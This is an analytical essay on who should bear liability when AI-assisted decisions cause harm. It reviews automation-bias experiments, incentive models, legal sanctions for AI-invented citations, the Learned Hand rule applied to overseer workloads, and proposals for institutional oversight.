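The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants others to carry more of the liability when AI harms patients. In October 2026, it published a framework that divides liability among doctors, developers and health systems. It also criticised contract clauses that shift a vendor's losses to its customers, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a product to share responsibility for its errors.

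The proposal responds to a real imbalance in how people assign blame. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Johns Hopkins researchers found people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since doctors often have no say in which system their hospital buys.

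But the shield might not cover the radiologist in Bernstein's experiments, because the software worked correctly and the radiologist's decision to overrule it led to the harm. A law that protects doctors when they follow a faulty product, but not when they reject a correct one, would give them another reason to agree with the software. The AMA's demand that companies disclose performance data could help more, because a radiologist would then have error rates to show the jury.

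## Whether the prospect of blame makes overseers more careful

In arguing for liability, Laux assumes that overseers will check more carefully if they may have to answer for their mistakes. Experiments support this only in part. People who feel accountable for how they use a machine tend to check it more, but telling doctors they are fully responsible, or paying people for accuracy, has often made little difference to the results. Careful checking also takes time, and the employer usually decides how much time the overseer has.

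### Students and pilots in simulated flights

Psychologists first studied the question in aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a baseline experiment that involved no accountability. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, such as watching gauges and following their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

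Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They relied on the aid even though they estimated that it announced only about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

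In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people show less automation bias if they expect to have to justify themselves to someone. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, did show less. In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins cites this result but questions whether such findings apply to today's technology.

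In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Airline pilots already answer for the lives on board, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

The pilots' own sense of accountability mattered more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers parallel experiments on students and pilots, reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more.

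A later experiment with 52 students, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, is more encouraging. The students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable for their performance.

### Doctors who bear full responsibility

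Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested the effect of responsibility on 96 licensed doctors in China. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis, the doctor saw ChatGPT's answer and could change their own if the two differed. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to four groups, which received different information about who was responsible:

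| Responsibility for the diagnosis | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Doctor and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminder of responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference, but with only 24 doctors in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points worse to 10 points better. The responsibility was also only a statement on a screen, with no patient or court involved. The low score for equal responsibility could be due to chance.

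The reminders at moments of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Doctors who received them and doctors in the equal responsibility group both changed their diagnoses more often than doctors who received no statement, but only the reminders improved accuracy. The improvement therefore cannot have come simply from doctors deferring to the AI more often.

Reminders of this kind work only if the overseer forms an opinion first. When a doctor and ChatGPT made the same mistake, there was no disagreement, so the doctor moved on to the next case. The official in the hypothetical benefits case looks at the score before forming his own view, so he would rarely disagree with it.

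### Why an overseer might choose not to check

Accepting a machine's answer can be a rational way to save effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who earns a reward for a correct decision, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and has to spend effort to work out the answer alone. This person accepts the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

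Suppose an overseer is right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent. If she values the effort of judging a case herself at £1, and the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add up to £10, she accepts any AI that is right at least 80 per cent of the time. She therefore accepts this one, although her own judgement is better. If a higher penalty brings the total to £50, her threshold rises to 88 per cent and she judges the case herself.

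In this model, blame makes people more careful by raising the penalty for a mistake. This works only if the overseer expects someone to discover her mistake and the penalty is the same whether she followed the AI or overruled it. However, the mock jurors in Bernstein's experiments were harsher on radiologists who had overruled a correct warning. Suppose a mistake costs her £50 if she followed the AI and £100 if she overruled it. With a 15 per cent chance of a penalty for following it and a 10 per cent chance for overruling it, the expected penalties are £7.50 and £10. She then has a reason to follow the AI even if checking takes no effort, and doubling both penalties would strengthen that reason.

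### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues then tested rewards on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants could accept the AI's answer or work out their own. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had worked out the answer themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus if they had worked out the answer themselves and the AI had low confidence on that photograph.

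| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people rely far less on the AI, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent on photographs that people usually identified better than the AI.

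To get the bonus, some participants chose to work out an answer themselves but then entered the AI's. Their comments confirmed this motive, and the behavior was most common when every photograph carried a bonus. Overseers could respond to blame in a similar way. If a department punished officials for confirming refusals in eight seconds, some might leave the file open for two minutes without reading it.

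Rewards for accuracy have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their judgements were correct. The bonus did not improve overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, but it appeared to help on harder items.

Shaw and Nave let people consult a chatbot while they answered questions. Participants did better when they were paid for each correct answer and given feedback, but wrong advice from the chatbot still reduced their performance. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants in this research got about 46 per cent of answers right without AI, 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong.

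### Sanctions against lawyers

The stakes in these experiments were small. Lawyers face more serious consequences for filing documents that cite cases invented by AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, records a $5,000 penalty in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. According to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), the number of US decisions in that database involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in 2026 by 10 October.

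Sanctions have clearly not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases, even though a lawyer can usually check within minutes whether a case exists. Sanctions may still have some effect, because the figures could also reflect many more lawyers using AI and judges getting better at spotting invented cases. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings lawyers leave unchecked, and how that share changes after a sanction.

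### Errors that effort may not prevent

Blame can prevent only the errors that people could avoid by trying harder. The knee-scan experiment that Bauer cites shows why this matters. Forty clinicians each read 200 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but they still made 290 errors with its help. The researchers attributed 132 of these to automation bias, because the clinician had been right alone but was wrong after seeing the AI's mistake.

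Those 132 errors came from 8,000 AI-assisted readings, and the AI corrected 833 mistakes. But when the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly alone, the clinician also got it wrong about a quarter of the time.

The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, displayed its confidence in each diagnosis and told them not to rely on it completely. The AI Act calls for much the same awareness of automation bias. Yet in interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. People will find it hard to resist an influence they do not notice, however severe the penalty.

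More effort might have prevented some of the errors, since the clinicians spent an average of 9.4 seconds on a knee scan with AI and 14 seconds without it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) likewise found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. Accountability could plausibly restore some of that effort, but the knee-scan experiment did not test whether it does.

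In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI's advice as a fair one's. Discrimination often appears only as a pattern across many decisions. An overseer who sees one application at a time may have nothing to notice, so punishing her for missing the discrimination would not help.

### The Learned Hand rule

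Negligence law does not require every possible precaution. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. English courts weigh similar factors without treating them as a formula.

Suppose an official's time costs £30 an hour. The software wrongly recommends refusal in 5 per cent of his files, and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant £600. A two-minute check catches 20 per cent of these errors and a ten-minute check catches 80 per cent:

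| | Two minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check per file | £1 | £5 |
| Chance that a file contains an error the check would catch | 1% | 4% |
| Expected loss prevented per file | £6 | £24 |

Both checks are worth more than they cost. The extra eight minutes cost £4 and prevent a further £18 of expected loss, so Hand's rule favours the longer check.

Whether the official is at fault for not doing it depends on his workload. If the department gives him 210 files in a seven-hour day, he has two minutes for each. He should use those two minutes, and clicking through a file in eight seconds would be careless even under that target. But if he spent ten minutes on each file, he would finish 42 and leave 168 applicants waiting. The burden on him is much greater than £4 worth of time, because he would also have to defy his managers.

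If the department instead gives the overseer 42 files a day, he has ten minutes for each and can no longer blame a lack of time. This also weakens his argument on causation. With two minutes a file, even a careful check would have caught only one error in five, so an applicant with no other evidence could not show that it would probably have helped her. With ten minutes, it would have caught four in five, so she could.

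### Why the person who sets the workload may be a better target

The department cannot use the official's excuses. It would need five officials instead of one to give each of the 210 files ten minutes. This would cost an extra £840 a day and prevent a further £3,780 of expected losses. On these figures, the department is careless under Hand's rule even if its official uses all the time he has.

A manager who sets the target can also prevent far more harm than any one official, because a single decision changes the time available for every file. The manager can compare officials' error rates and see how often they overrule the software, while each official knows only his own cases. Suing the official might make him work harder within his two minutes, but it would not give him the other eight minutes.

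The right amount of checking depends on how often the software is wrong. If it were wrong in fewer than about 1.1 per cent of files, the extra eight minutes would cost more than the losses they prevented. In a similar calculation in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error. The experiment tested this threshold on an AI reviewer, so it does not show how people would behave.

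Hand's rule is harder to apply when the AI detects patterns that people cannot see. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that the burden of checking then approaches infinity, because the task exceeds human abilities. A court could hardly blame the overseer for failing at it, but it could still ask why the employer relied on a check that could not work.

Htin would therefore require deployers to design oversight around what people can do. For example, judges could record their reasoning before they see a risk score, and hospitals could train doctors on cases in which the AI fails. Htin would also require developers to show that people can oversee their systems, citing the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can add a clear warning once, but without it thousands of overseers would each have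 to work around the problem.

### When it makes sense to hold the operator liable

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* to examine whether the law should hold the developer or the operator liable. The operator is an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that could harm the patient. She can ask an AI for a recommendation and then spend effort checking whether it rests on false information. She cannot see how much the developer has invested in making the AI accurate.

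If the operator is liable, she bears the cost of the harm, so she has the right incentives when choosing a treatment and checking the AI. But the developer has too little reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable instead, it invests more in accuracy, but the operator has less reason to check because someone else will pay.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is desirable only where monitoring the AI is critical and liability induces the operator to do it. Once the AI is accurate enough not to need checks, developer liability works better. They also consider a rule under which operators who check properly escape liability and the developer pays instead. This rule further weakens the case for blanket operator liability, but courts would need evidence of the checks. In their model, a more accurate AI may also lead operators to stop checking while checks are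 still worthwhile.

The operator in this model decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. That describes a self-employed doctor or a law firm better than a benefits official, whose employer chooses the software and sets the pace of work. The official's department is closer to the model's operator. Even for independent experts, the experiments give only limited support for the idea that liability improves monitoring.

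### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to relying on individual overseers at all. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require, yet the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because a person appears to be in control. Agencies and software vendors can then shift accountability to front-line staff. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green mainly criticizes the law that puts the person in that position.

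He proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. Second, it would have to publish the justification and get democratic approval before using the system.

The benefits department could gather such evidence by hiding 100 known errors among its officials' files. If officials who had two minutes per file caught only 20, the department could not present their checks as an adequate safeguard. It would have to allow more time, improve the software or give up the plan. Unlike a damages claim, the test would also happen before any applicant lost money.

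Green's proposal addresses the causes of failure better than a lawsuit against one official. But the value of approval depends on the information reviewers receive. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt after reading a proposal that no longer mentioned income averaging. Public review might have exposed the omission, but officials can mislead the public as well as ministers. Institutional oversight therefore still needs consequences for individuals who deceive reviewers.

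### Keeping liability for intent and gross negligence

One compromise is to make individuals pay only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, as Germany does when a public body seeks to recover from an official compensation it has paid to a victim. The victim could still claim from the employer for ordinary carelessness. The law would have to preserve that claim expressly, because an employer is vicariously liable only if its employee has committed a wrong.

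This rule would cover the conduct that blame is most likely to change, such as watching a television show or inventing a record of a check. An overseer can choose not to do these things, whereas noticing every error after hours of correct results isn't simply a matter of choice. The rule should also apply to managers, so that an executive could be personally liable for setting an impossible target after seeing evidence that officials miss most errors.

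The main weakness of this division of liability is that overseers would have little financial reason to avoid ordinary carelessness. The employer would still have a financial reason to prevent it, and could give overseers more time or better software, or discipline them. None of the experiments tested this arrangement, so its effect on everyday checking is uncertain.

Courts would also have to judge how the overseer reached the decision, not just whether it was wrong. An official who is given ten minutes for each file but confirms 300 refusals in eight seconds each might have to repay some of the compensation. A colleague who reads the evidence, records her reasons and makes an honest mistake would owe nothing, whether she followed the software or overruled it. She would then have no financial reason to agree with the software.
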